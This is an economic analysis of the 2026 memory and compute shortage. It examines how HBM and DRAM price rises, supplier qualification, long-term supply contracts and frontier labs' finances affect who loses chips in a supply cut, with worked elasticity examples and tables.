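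HBM prices seem likely to catch up. *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that the average price will rise by 121% in 2027. Until then, a supplier whose price is too low to balance supply and demand has to choose among its customers by something other than price. SK Hynix said in October 2026 that customers were requesting more than twice the HBM it could supply (이, *"일단 물량부터 달라"…HBM 품귀에 엔비디아도 눈높이 낮췄다*). Buyers often ask for more than they need during a shortage, so the true excess may be smaller.

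### Who went without

Price rationing is easier to see in ordinary memory. According to TrendForce figures in IT Home's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), DRAM contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 40% in the third, and are forecast to rise 20% in the fourth. Together these increases would triple the price in nine months.

Phone makers cut back sharply. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter shipments at 255.3 million, down 22% from a year earlier, while memory costs rose by about 350%. IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026) reports that some makers also put less memory in each phone, so phone makers' total use of memory may have fallen by more than 22%.

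PC shipments fell by almost as much, down 20.1% from 78.5 million to 62.7 million, according to IDC data reported in Lilly's *PC Shipments Plunge 20% Amid Warning The Worst Is Yet To Come* (2026). Part of this fall occurred because sellers had stocked up early in the year to avoid price rises and so had less to buy in the third quarter (IDC, *PC Market Woes Continue*, 2026).

Timing also distorts the figures for graphics cards. Desktop card shipments fell 9.9% from the previous quarter to 11.2 million in the third quarter, while shipments of data-centre GPU boards rose 29% (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). Card shipments usually rise in that quarter, by 13.6% on average over ten years (Peddie, 2026, *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*). But second-quarter shipments had reached a four-year high of 12.5 million despite record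 prices, which Peddie attributed to gamers buying before prices rose further (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*). Third-quarter shipments were down only 6.6% from a year earlier.

This problem affects full-year forecasts less. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) forecasts that phone shipments will fall 16.7% in 2026 as the average price rises 27.6% to $581. Counterpoint Research, as reported by IANS, predicts a smaller fall of 13.9% in 2026, followed by another 6% in 2027. Both forecasts imply that many consumers would lose out for more than a few months.

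The poorest buyers lost most, much as Weitzman's model of price rationing would predict. ICTbusiness' *IDC Reports a 6.7% YoY Drop in Smartphone Shipments in 2Q26* (2026) quotes an IDC analyst's estimate that memory made up over 65% of the cost of parts in the cheapest phones by the second quarter of 2026. Makers of these phones could not absorb the higher cost of memory, and they lost market share to Apple and Samsung, which sell more expensive models. Among PC makers, Apple's shipments fell 11.3% and HP's fell 30.9%.

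Suppliers also decided some of this allocation directly. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that memory makers kept phone makers' quotas tight as they moved capacity to servers, and that they may cut supply to PC makers in 2027. A phone maker willing to pay the going price could therefore still get less memory than it wanted.

Phone and PC makers may be unable to give up much more memory without drastically cutting output. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) says they were nearing the limit of what they could pay, and that this was slowing the rise in prices. Price caps in multi-year contracts, which covered nearly half of purchases, also slowed it.

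### Why AI buyers can pay more for memory

Phone makers and cloud companies want memory because they can use it in something their customers will pay for. Economists call this derived demand. Suppose that every product needs a fixed amount of memory, that sellers pass on the full cost of any price rise, and that other costs do not change. Then

elasticity of demand for memory = memory's share of the product's cost × elasticity of demand for the product.

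Other things equal, when the price of memory rises, the buyers who cut back least are those for whom memory is a small part of the total cost. Suppose memory is 10% of a product's cost, and customers buy 2% fewer products for each 1% rise in the product's price. A 1% rise in the price of memory then raises the product's cost by 0.1%. If the maker raises its price by the same percentage, sales fall by 0.2%, and it needs 0.2% less memory.

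In 2025, HBM seemed to be a small part of the cost of AI data centres. Epoch's estimate for HBM, about $32 billion, was roughly 8% of the approximately $410 billion in capital expenditure by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026) cites TrendForce figures that put memory at about 20% of a laptop's hardware cost by January 2026. If demand for both products had an elasticity of 1, a 10% rise in memory prices would have reduced purchases of AI data centres by about 0.8% and purchases of laptops by about 2%.

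The 8% figure is only a rough comparison, because other companies also bought HBM and the four cloud companies also spent money on buildings and non-AI equipment. Memory is a far higher share of chip designers' spending on accelerator components. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% (range 54–73%) at the end of 2025. Total component spending grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Cloud companies pay much more for a finished accelerator than its parts cost, so memory prices matter less to them than to chip designers.

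By 2026, even the cloud companies were spending a large share of their capital budgets on memory. SemiAnalysis estimates that all types of memory account for about 30% of hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), a later estimate, puts DRAM and flash storage at 47% of major cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

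Memory's share of the cost of parts also rose for PCs. Mynavi News' *世界PC出荷が約20%減、メモリ・SSDの価格高騰が直撃* (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's estimates for a PC that sold for $699 in early 2025. Its parts cost $435 then and the full $699 by the third quarter of 2026. Memory rose from 5% to 20% of that cost, and storage from 11% to 22%.

The estimates below cover different things, so they are only loosely comparable. The last column applies the formula with a product elasticity of 1 in every case, to isolate the effect of the cost share.

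| Product and period | Memory's share of cost | Fall in purchases if memory prices rise 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending, 2025 (HBM only) | 8% | 0.8% |
| Cloud spending, 2026 (all memory, Tom's Hardware) | 30% | 3.0% |
| Cloud spending, 2026 (DRAM and flash, TrendForce) | 47% | 4.7% |
| Laptop hardware, January 2026 (Sharma) | 20% | 2.0% |
| PC parts, third quarter of 2026 (DRAM and storage, Mynavi News) | 42% | 4.2% |
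| Cheapest phones, second quarter of 2026 (ICTbusiness) | over 65% | over 6.5% |

If TrendForce and Omdia are right, memory is now at least as large a share of costs for cloud companies as for PC makers. Suppose AI buyers purchase a quarter of all memory, and demand for AI and for PCs has the same elasticity. If memory is 8% of costs for AI and 20% for PCs, the formula from the previous section gives AI buyers a pass-through of about 0.5. If the shares are 47% and 42%, the pass-through is about 1.1, so AI buyers have no protection from a shortage.

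AI buyers kept buying anyway, which suggests that their main advantage in 2026 was fast-growing budgets rather than the cost share. TrendForce expects major cloud companies' capital expenditure to rise by 98% in 2026, while many consumers could keep their old phones longer if prices rose.

A company with a fixed budget would be far more exposed. If the price of memory doubles, it can buy about 7% less equipment if memory is 8% of its spending, and about 23% less if memory is 30%. Even companies with growing budgets may have less to spend on everything else. TrendForce expects cloud companies' capital expenditure to grow by another 50% in 2027, but its forecast of memory's share implies that their non-memory spending would fall by about 9%.

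Designers can soften the effect by putting less memory in each accelerator, so the formula's fixed proportions are a simplification. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reported in September that Nvidia was moving a planned accelerator from twelve-layer DRAM stacks to eight-layer ones. If each die's capacity stayed the same, each accelerator would have a third less memory, and the same supply of dies would be enough for 50% more accelerators.

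If HBM supply fell by 20%, a designer could keep its number of accelerators unchanged by building 60% of them with the smaller stacks. These accelerators would be worse at jobs that need a lot of memory, and IT Home reports that memory in the smaller stacks is expected to cost 10–20% more per gigabit. The change also takes time, since Samsung and SK Hynix were preparing to produce eight-layer HBM4 only from the second quarter of 2027, according to 이. Use of the smaller stacks may also be limited. *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить* cites a later report that most Rubin products would keep twelve layers.

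### When only some suppliers' HBM will work

HBM from one supplier cannot immediately replace HBM from another. Before buying in volume, a chip designer has to qualify a supplier's stacks, which means testing that they run fast enough, stay cool enough and work reliably in a particular accelerator. A supplier that fails may have to change its design or manufacturing process and submit new samples.

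Memory that met the industry standard could still be too slow for Rubin as Nvidia had planned it. The HBM4 standard specifies up to 8 gigabits per second for each data connection, or pin. Nvidia's requirement rose from 9 to about 11 during 2025 and later reached 11.7, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* (2026). Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that memory makers were struggling to reach about 11 at acceptable yields, and that Micron was behind Samsung and SK Hynix.

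Nvidia has since reportedly lowered its requirement to 9.6 gigabits per second. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that the company also cut Rubin's published memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second. Nvidia has not explained the change, but a lower requirement should let it use more of the memory its suppliers produce. A designer could also lower its requirement after an accident, though the chip would be slower.

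Where no such compromise is available, a disruption at one supplier can hurt one designer badly. Suppose the world makes 100 units of HBM, of which one supplier makes 50, and a designer uses 40 of those in an accelerator that works only with that supplier's stacks. A fire then destroys 20 of the supplier's units, or 20% of world output. Even if the designer outbids all the supplier's other customers, it can get only 30 units, 25% fewer than it had planned. It therefore loses a larger share of its supply than the world as a whole, with a pass-through of 1.25.

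Together, the labs that rely on this accelerator would face the same loss. The richest could outbid the others for the remaining chips, and a lab whose software already runs on another designer's chips could try to rent more of those. A lab with neither option would have to wait until the designer qualified another supplier. Building new factories would take even longer, though according to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to buy production lines and chipmaking machines for SK Hynix.

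## How much compute the leading labs could still take from others

When chip designers cannot get more memory or packaging, a lab can still gain compute by renting machines that other companies would have used. How much it can gain depends on headroom, the share of the world's AI compute that frontier labs do not yet use but could bid for.

### What the labs used at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. One of them, SpaceXAI, is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI. The last column shows each median as a share of the world total of about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

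| Lab | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 38% |

By these medians, the labs could still take at most 62% of the world's AI compute from others. The world total is uncertain too. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the estimate that 16 million were running assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. If the delay were two quarters, only about 12 million would have been running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five labs would then have used about half of the total.

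The estimate for OpenAI has the firmest basis, because OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts per GPU but counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. A gigawatt can therefore run about 0.7 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 1.2 million H100s. As a check, Epoch also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

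Epoch's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, which seems low given that it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. But it may have added much of that capacity late in the year, and it uses cheaper chips. Two Amazon campuses that probably serve Anthropic together held 500,000–700,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rents many more chips elsewhere, so a total above 1 million is plausible.

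The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders know little about how their parent companies divide their chips. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because most of its compute is in two well-documented data centres in Memphis.

The labs have clearly grown since Epoch AI made these estimates, which it had not updated by late November 2026. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would each end the year with more than 5 gigawatts.

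### How much of the rest is for sale

Some of the remaining compute would be hard to obtain at any price. Epoch AI thinks the other users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models (models anyone can download), and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics. But Meta and Google also use some of this compute for the recommendation systems that choose their posts and advertisements. Improvements to these systems could easily be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta, so a lab would have to pay a lot for those chips. Long-term contracts also cover much of the capacity that cloud companies rent out.

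Suppose labs plan to buy 40% of new accelerators and output falls 20% below plan. For the labs to get all the chips they planned to buy, other buyers have to give up a third of their planned purchases. If half of the chips planned for those buyers are out of the labs' reach, the buyers of the other half have to give up two thirds of theirs. A headroom of 62% can therefore protect the labs much less than it seems to.

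### Signs that the labs are gaining share

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. Epoch's figures imply that OpenAI's share rose from about 7% to about 11% during 2025.

On the same figures, the compute available to everyone except OpenAI still grew almost threefold, so this did not require anyone to go without compute.

Rental prices are better evidence that buyers were competing for the same machines. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Demand for open-weight models may also have been surging, so the price rise does not prove that the two labs were outbidding everyone else.

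In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to lease computing power from SpaceX, including all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its reported cloud bill for 2025. Measured against Epoch's December estimates, Colossus 1 accounted for about half of xAI's compute and would increase Anthropic's by a quarter.

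The deal shows that a lab with enough money can take over a large existing cluster. However, the compute moved from one frontier lab to another, so the five labs' combined share stayed the same. xAI was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which made Colossus 1 easier to give up. In a sudden chip shortage, an owner might not expect replacements so soon.

Such deals are also unusual. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that compute normally costs $10–15 million per megawatt a year, while SpaceX had charged Anthropic and Google $25–40 million. SpaceX could charge that much because it had built its data centres without first finding a customer. Most cloud companies need a signed contract before anyone will lend them the money to build, so their capacity already has a user when it opens. Patel named Meta as another company that builds first and can later choose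 whether to use its compute or sell it.

### An earlier forecast of rising shares

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, predicted in April 2025 that the leading labs would take a growing share. He wrote the forecast to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems come to automate AI research by 2027. It splits the yearly growth of the leading lab's compute into two factors:

growth in the lab's compute = growth in world compute × growth in the lab's share

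3.4 ≈ 2.25 × 1.5

The 2.25 figure assumes that each year chips become 1.35 times as efficient and chip production grows by a factor of 1.65. Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit production. He projected that OpenAI, his example of a leading lab, would increase its share of world compute from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027.

The table compares the forecast for 2025 with Epoch's later estimates.

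| Measure | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 16 million in operation, 20 million sold |
| Growth in world stock during 2025 | 2.1 times | about 3 times |
| Yearly growth in the leading lab's compute | 3.4 times | 4.5 times (OpenAI, 2025) |
| Yearly growth in the leading lab's share | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

The prediction for the lab's share has been very accurate so far, but world supply grew faster than Dean expected. This is partly because Dean assumed a world stock of 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch's figures imply roughly 5–7 million.

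One year is a short period to judge from, and compute may now be concentrating faster. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together are taking about a third of the compute that comes online in 2026, and that under contracts already signed they will get 40–50% of what comes online in 2027.

### Whether the labs can pay

Revenue has grown even faster than Dean expected. He forecast 2026 revenue of $45 billion for the leading lab. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, about the company's October 2026 filing, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Bloomberg later put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Another quarter at that level would bring the year's total to about $50 billion.

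OpenAI publishes less, but *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the company's revenue at a yearly rate of over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year before. It puts Anthropic's at $65 billion at the end of July, based on an unnamed source, though Anthropic's third-quarter revenue fits that figure well. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable because, when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share.

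Compute has also become easier for Anthropic to afford. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company's compute and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic also has a large reserve. The blogger thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of that. In the earlier base example, labs had to spend 21% more to keep their loss to 8%. On Anthropic's current compute bill of about $40 billion a year, that would be an extra $8 billion a year, which its reserve could cover for several years.

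Most of that money probably has a use already. Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres, according to a New York Times tally cited by the Indian Express. That averages about $80 billion a year, twice what Anthropic spends now, though some of the agreements are conditional. One agreement commits Anthropic to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, as Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports.

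OpenAI depends more on outside money. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than a year's revenue at its August rate. It can draw on a recent funding round, which the host of Patel's March interview said OpenAI had just announced at $110 billion.

Few independent labs could match these sums. You and Bye report that every other company devoted to developing AI models earned less than $1 billion a year in revenue, according to the latest figures they had. The rivals with comparable resources are parts of much larger companies.

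The labs' advantage is smaller against buyers who have good uses for compute. Patel points out that almost anyone can rent a rack of Nvidia chips, run an open-weight model on it and earn slightly more than the rent. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt a year to take 70–80% of new compute in 2028, compared with $10–15 million now. He believes they could afford it if they keep releasing their best models. Safety concerns and regulation have delayed some releases, and longer delays would reduce what the labs earn from each megawatt and therefore what they can bid.

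### If the shortage also frightens investors

The cause of a shortage affects how investors react. A fire at one memory plant would raise the price of compute without making AI products less useful, and investors might even pay more for a lab with plenty of capacity under contract. A blockade of Taiwan would also cut chip supply, but share prices would probably crash and lenders would probably become cautious about everything that depends on chips.

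Investors were already nervous in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares. By October, Bloomberg was calling Anthropic's listing, which could raise as much as $100 billion, a test of investors' appetite after weeks of concern about high valuations. OpenAI had postponed its own listing to 2027. Another weakness, which Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, is that Anthropic has committed to years of payments while its customers can leave at any time.

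Some of the labs' investors also supply them with compute. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and rent compute to it. In its April deal with Anthropic, Amazon invested $5 billion and may invest up to $20 billion more. A shock that hurt the cloud companies could reduce a lab's funding and its supply of chips at the same time. But these companies would lose a major customer if the lab failed, so they have a strong reason to keep it going.

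Weak revenue could directly reduce the compute a lab gets. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, said in a securities filing that Anthropic's use of new capacity depends on its commercial performance, according to a press report quoted in the forum post *Anthropic announces deal with Google Broadcom says revenue has tripled*.

Even a modest loss of funding would remove the protection. Suppose that in the base example the labs' budget for accelerators falls by 10% instead of growing, while other buyers respond to price as before. The price then rises about 18%. Other buyers lose about 18% of their planned purchases, and the labs lose about 23% of theirs. The labs' pass-through is almost 1.2, so they lose more than they would if suppliers had cut every order by the same percentage.

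If the scare instead reduces every buyer's demand by 10%, the labs lose about 19%, close to the average. A scare endangers them if it hits AI start-ups harder than other buyers. Buyers such as Google and Meta have advertising profits to draw on, although Epoch AI notes that data-centre spending now takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the build-out.

A lab's existing cash would delay the effect. Anthropic could probably keep bidding through a few bad months, but a lab that needed to raise money in those months might have to accept a smaller share of the chips. Contracts under which a lab pays only for capacity that arrives would also help, since its bill would fall if chips were late.

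### How the headroom runs out

Labs whose compute grows faster than the world's eventually run out of compute to take from others. Epoch AI illustrates this with two labs that together start with 20% of world compute, roughly the share OpenAI and Anthropic held at the end of 2025. The labs' compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

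The leading labs' share of new chips is larger than their share of the existing stock because their compute grows faster than the world's. If the labs quadruple their compute in a year while the world's total triples, the labs add three times what they had and the world adds twice what it had. The labs' share of the year's new compute is therefore one and a half times their share of the stock at the start of the year.

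The table extends Epoch's illustration to show what a 20% cut in new chips would do in each year. It uses the elasticities from the base example, 0.3 for the labs and 1.2 for everyone else. The cut in each row is a separate event, and the calculation ignores the retirement of old chips.

| Year | Two labs' share of the stock at year-end | Share of the year's new compute | Price rise after a 20% cut | Labs' loss | Pass-through |
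|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27% | 30% | 28% | 7% | 0.4 |
| 2027 | 36% | 40% | 32% | 8% | 0.4 |
| 2028 | 47% | 53% | 38% | 9% | 0.5 |
| 2029 | 63% | 71% | 53% | 12% | 0.6 |
| 2030 | 84% | 95% | 94% | 18% | 0.9 |

The shares of new compute for 2026 and 2027 are close to Patel's estimates, although he used different data. The shares for later years are much less certain, because the labs would have to keep quadrupling their compute while prices rose.

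The labs' protection weakens slowly until about 2028 and then quickly. When labs buy 80% of output, a 20% cut raises the price by about 64%. The labs' purchases fall by about 14%, and other buyers' purchases fall by about 45%. The labs' pass-through is about 0.7, up from 0.4 in the base example, and they have to raise their spending by 41% instead of 21% to get this weaker protection.

These figures may still be too favourable to the labs. As the labs take over the market, the remaining buyers are likely to be those with the most valuable uses for compute, who will not give it up easily. If those buyers have an elasticity of 0.6 instead of 1.2, the labs lose about 17%.

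If all five leading labs grow this fast, they will sooner run out of compute to take from others. Starting from 38% of the world's compute, they would reach 80% in a little over two and a half years. After that, their combined compute could hardly grow faster than world supply. Epoch AI estimates that continuing to quadruple their compute would then require data-centre spending to more than double every year. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that hyperscalers' spending will grow much more slowly, from $770 billion in 2026 to over $1 trillion in 2027.

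One lab can be well protected even if the leading labs as a group are not. Suppose the richest lab buys 20% of output with a demand elasticity of 0.1, the other leading labs buy 60% with an elasticity of 0.5, and everyone else buys the remaining 20% with an elasticity of 1.2. A 20% cut in supply then raises the price by about 52%. The richest lab loses 4% of its planned purchases, while the other leading labs lose 19%, close to the 20% they would lose if suppliers cut every order equally.

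The world's largest training run would be fairly safe in this example if the richest lab were training it. The fourth or fifth lab would have to shrink its plans, or might decide its chips were worth more to a rival. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five at the end of 2025, and its parent company now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

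## Long-term supply contracts and who they protect

By late 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had promised much of their memory output for the next several years under long-term agreements, which fix in advance how much a customer will buy. After a fire or an earthquake, a lab could bid only for output that was not already committed. The bidding examples so far assume instead that everything a factory makes is for sale when a shortage begins.

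### What a long-term agreement fixes

The fullest public description of these contracts is in *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, the transcript of Micron's June 2026 investor call. Micron had signed 16 by then. Each is a take-or-pay contract, which obliges the customer to take a set volume or pay for it anyway. Most run five years, from 2026 to the end of 2030, while those with car-industry customers generally last three.

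The largest contracts also set a price ceiling and floor. The ceiling for existing products is the market price in the second quarter of 2026. The floor is high enough to give Micron a better gross margin than in the best quarter of any earlier boom. Customers agreed to provide $22 billion as security, including about $18 billion in cash, which Micron will return towards the second half of the term. A customer that abandons its contract loses its money, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*.

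Based on TrendForce's figures for DRAM contract prices in the second half of 2026, a customer paying the ceiling price would be paying about 40% less than the market price by the end of the year.

An accident that raised prices further would not raise this customer's bill. In the earlier example, labs on a fixed budget lost 18% of their purchases in a 20% shortage because they could not spend more. A contract at the ceiling price would let them keep those purchases without spending more.

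Buyers of HBM get less protection from the price ceiling than buyers of ordinary memory, because Micron negotiates a separate premium for each new product. Micron (2026) expects to start volume production of HBM4E, the successor to HBM4, in 2027. A customer that moves to HBM4E will have a claim on supply, but not at a price settled in 2026.

Other memory makers ask for similar commitments. Customers used to rely on informal deals for long-term supply. According to a Citi analyst quoted in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, both sides now want binding contracts of up to five years, with customers prepaying 25–30% of the purchase cost or sharing the cost of new factories. The customers that reportedly offered to buy production lines for SK Hynix could ask for first claim on the output, but a line ordered after an accident would start producing too late to ease that shortage.

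### How much memory is under contract

In September, *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who put the share of capacity committed under long-term contracts at about 70% for Samsung and SK Hynix, 60% for Micron and 50% for Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash storage. In October, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reported that AI companies and cloud providers were signing for three to five years.

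The companies' own figures are lower than 70% or refer to later years. In June, Micron's signed contracts covered only about 20% of its DRAM volume. It expected about half or more of its revenue to come under such contracts once it had signed all the ones it planned. Samsung hopes to have 60–70% of its capacity under contract by 2030, according to *Samsung почти распродала мощности по выпуску памяти до 2029 года* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts* reports that SK Hynix plans to sell more than half of its 2027 and 2028 output this way. The 70% figure therefore probably includes deals still under negotiation, or capacity that suppliers had set aside for them.

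The Wall Street Journal reported in November that SK Hynix had sold out of DRAM and HBM through 2029. If long-term agreements cover only part of that output, the company must have promised the rest under shorter or looser arrangements, which may be easier to break.

The same report said that Micron had presold at least $150 billion of supply. This matches the figure for remaining performance obligations in The Business Times' *Micron’s AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*. Micron calculates it from the minimum volumes and prices in its contracts, so the company expects to earn well above that amount. Customers had by then pledged $32 billion as security, about 21% of the total and a little below the Citi analyst's range.

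HBM seems to be more fully committed than memory as a whole. Samsung has sold out its HBM for 2027, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*, and Micron had agreements for most of its 2027 output by the end of September.

### A 20% loss when 70% is committed

Suppose memory makers plan to produce 100 units and have committed 70 of them under contract. An accident then cuts output to 80. If the makers honour every contract, contract holders still receive all 70 units, while other customers get 10 of the 30 they had expected to buy, a loss of two thirds.

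More generally, if suppliers have committed a share *c* of planned output and lose a share *s*, buyers without contracts lose *s*/(1 − *c*) of their supply, as long as the remaining output covers the contracts.

The table shows what happens to rich labs that have no contract. It applies the earlier base example to the uncommitted part of the market, where labs make 40% of the purchases with an elasticity of 0.3 and other buyers make 60% with an elasticity of 1.2. Total output falls by 20% in every row.

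| Share of planned output under contract | Fall in uncommitted supply | Price rise for uncommitted supply | Loss of labs without contracts | Loss of other buyers without contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 32% | 8% | 28% |
| 20% | 25% | 43% | 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 40% | 93% | 18% | 55% |
| 60% | 50% | 153% | 24% | 67% |
| 70% | 67% | 401% | 38% | 86% |

When contracts cover 70% of output, the price rises fivefold. The labs spend three times what they had planned and still lose 38% of their purchases, so their pass-through is 1.9. They would have been better off if suppliers had cut every customer by 20%. In this example, that is true whenever contracts cover more than about 54% of output. Buyers' elasticity would probably change over a fivefold price rise, so the last row is only a rough guide.

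The calculation treats contracted supply as unavailable to buyers without contracts, but some of it returns to the market in accelerators, which a lab with no memory contract can still buy or rent. If every contract holder resold to the highest bidder, chips would go to roughly the same buyers as under ordinary price rationing, and the contract holders would keep the profit. The last row better describes a company that needs memory for its own chip, or a lab whose chip designer has no contract.

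If HBM suppliers have committed more than 80% of their planned output, they cannot meet every contract after losing 20% of it, even if they deliver nothing to anyone else. Contract holders as a group would lose at least 11% of their contracted supply if 90% of output were committed, and 20% if all of it were. In 2027, with HBM close to sold out, a contract might offer little protection against an accident of this size. Each customer's loss would depend on how its supplier divided the shortfall.

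### Who signed the contracts

Micron said its 16 contracts were with four very large customers, three medium-sized ones and nine smaller ones from the car industry. It did not name the four largest, though Lichtenberg describes them as hyperscalers. In *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*, Wang (2026) reported in July that five leading data-centre customers had signed five-year agreements with Samsung and five more were close to signing. By November Samsung had ten contracts and was negotiating with about ten more companies.

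Some of the buyers that labs might hope to outbid also have contracts. Micron has agreed to supply General Motors with memory and storage for its vehicles (AutoTechInsight, *Micron signs long-term memory supply agreement with General Motors*, 2026). Companies that make cars, phones and telecoms equipment are also interested in long-term supply from Samsung. Each such contract leaves less memory for labs to bid for.

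Most frontier labs do not directly buy the memory for their accelerators, so a memory contract helps a lab only if the company that signed it passes on the benefit. Even a lab with a well-supplied cloud provider can lose compute if its contract lets the provider deliver late or use the chips elsewhere.

Micron (2026) announced in June that it had signed an agreement to supply Anthropic with products from across its range of data-centre memory and storage. Micron also invested in Anthropic, which gives it a further reason to keep the lab supplied. Micron did not publish volumes or prices, so it is unclear how much of Anthropic's needs the deal would cover.

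Micron's HBM would give Anthropic more accelerators only if a chip designer used it in chips meant for Anthropic and TSMC or another firm packaged them. The ordinary memory and storage would be easier to use because server makers can install them without redesigning the accelerator.

OpenAI tried to secure memory earlier, but the publicly known commitments are weaker. In 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI та Samsung спільно розроблятимуть нове покоління ШІ-чипів*. Letters of intent usually leave price, volume and delivery dates to a later contract, and unless they say otherwise, neither side has to go through with the deal.

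Almost a year later, an OpenAI spokesperson referred to the letter with Samsung and said there was nothing new to announce, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*. The two companies seem to have moved further on making chips. The head of OpenAI's Korean business said joint production and research on OpenAI's next-generation processors was one of the areas where the company had made the most progress with Samsung.

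OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then visited South Korea on 31 October 2026. He met executives from Samsung and SK, according to *Sam Altman meets with Samsung, SK as memory crunch deepens* (Wang, 2026). TechRadar reports that he brought OpenAI's head of hardware and that neither company announced a new memory deal. Days earlier, Altman had called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's DRAM sits in personal computers.

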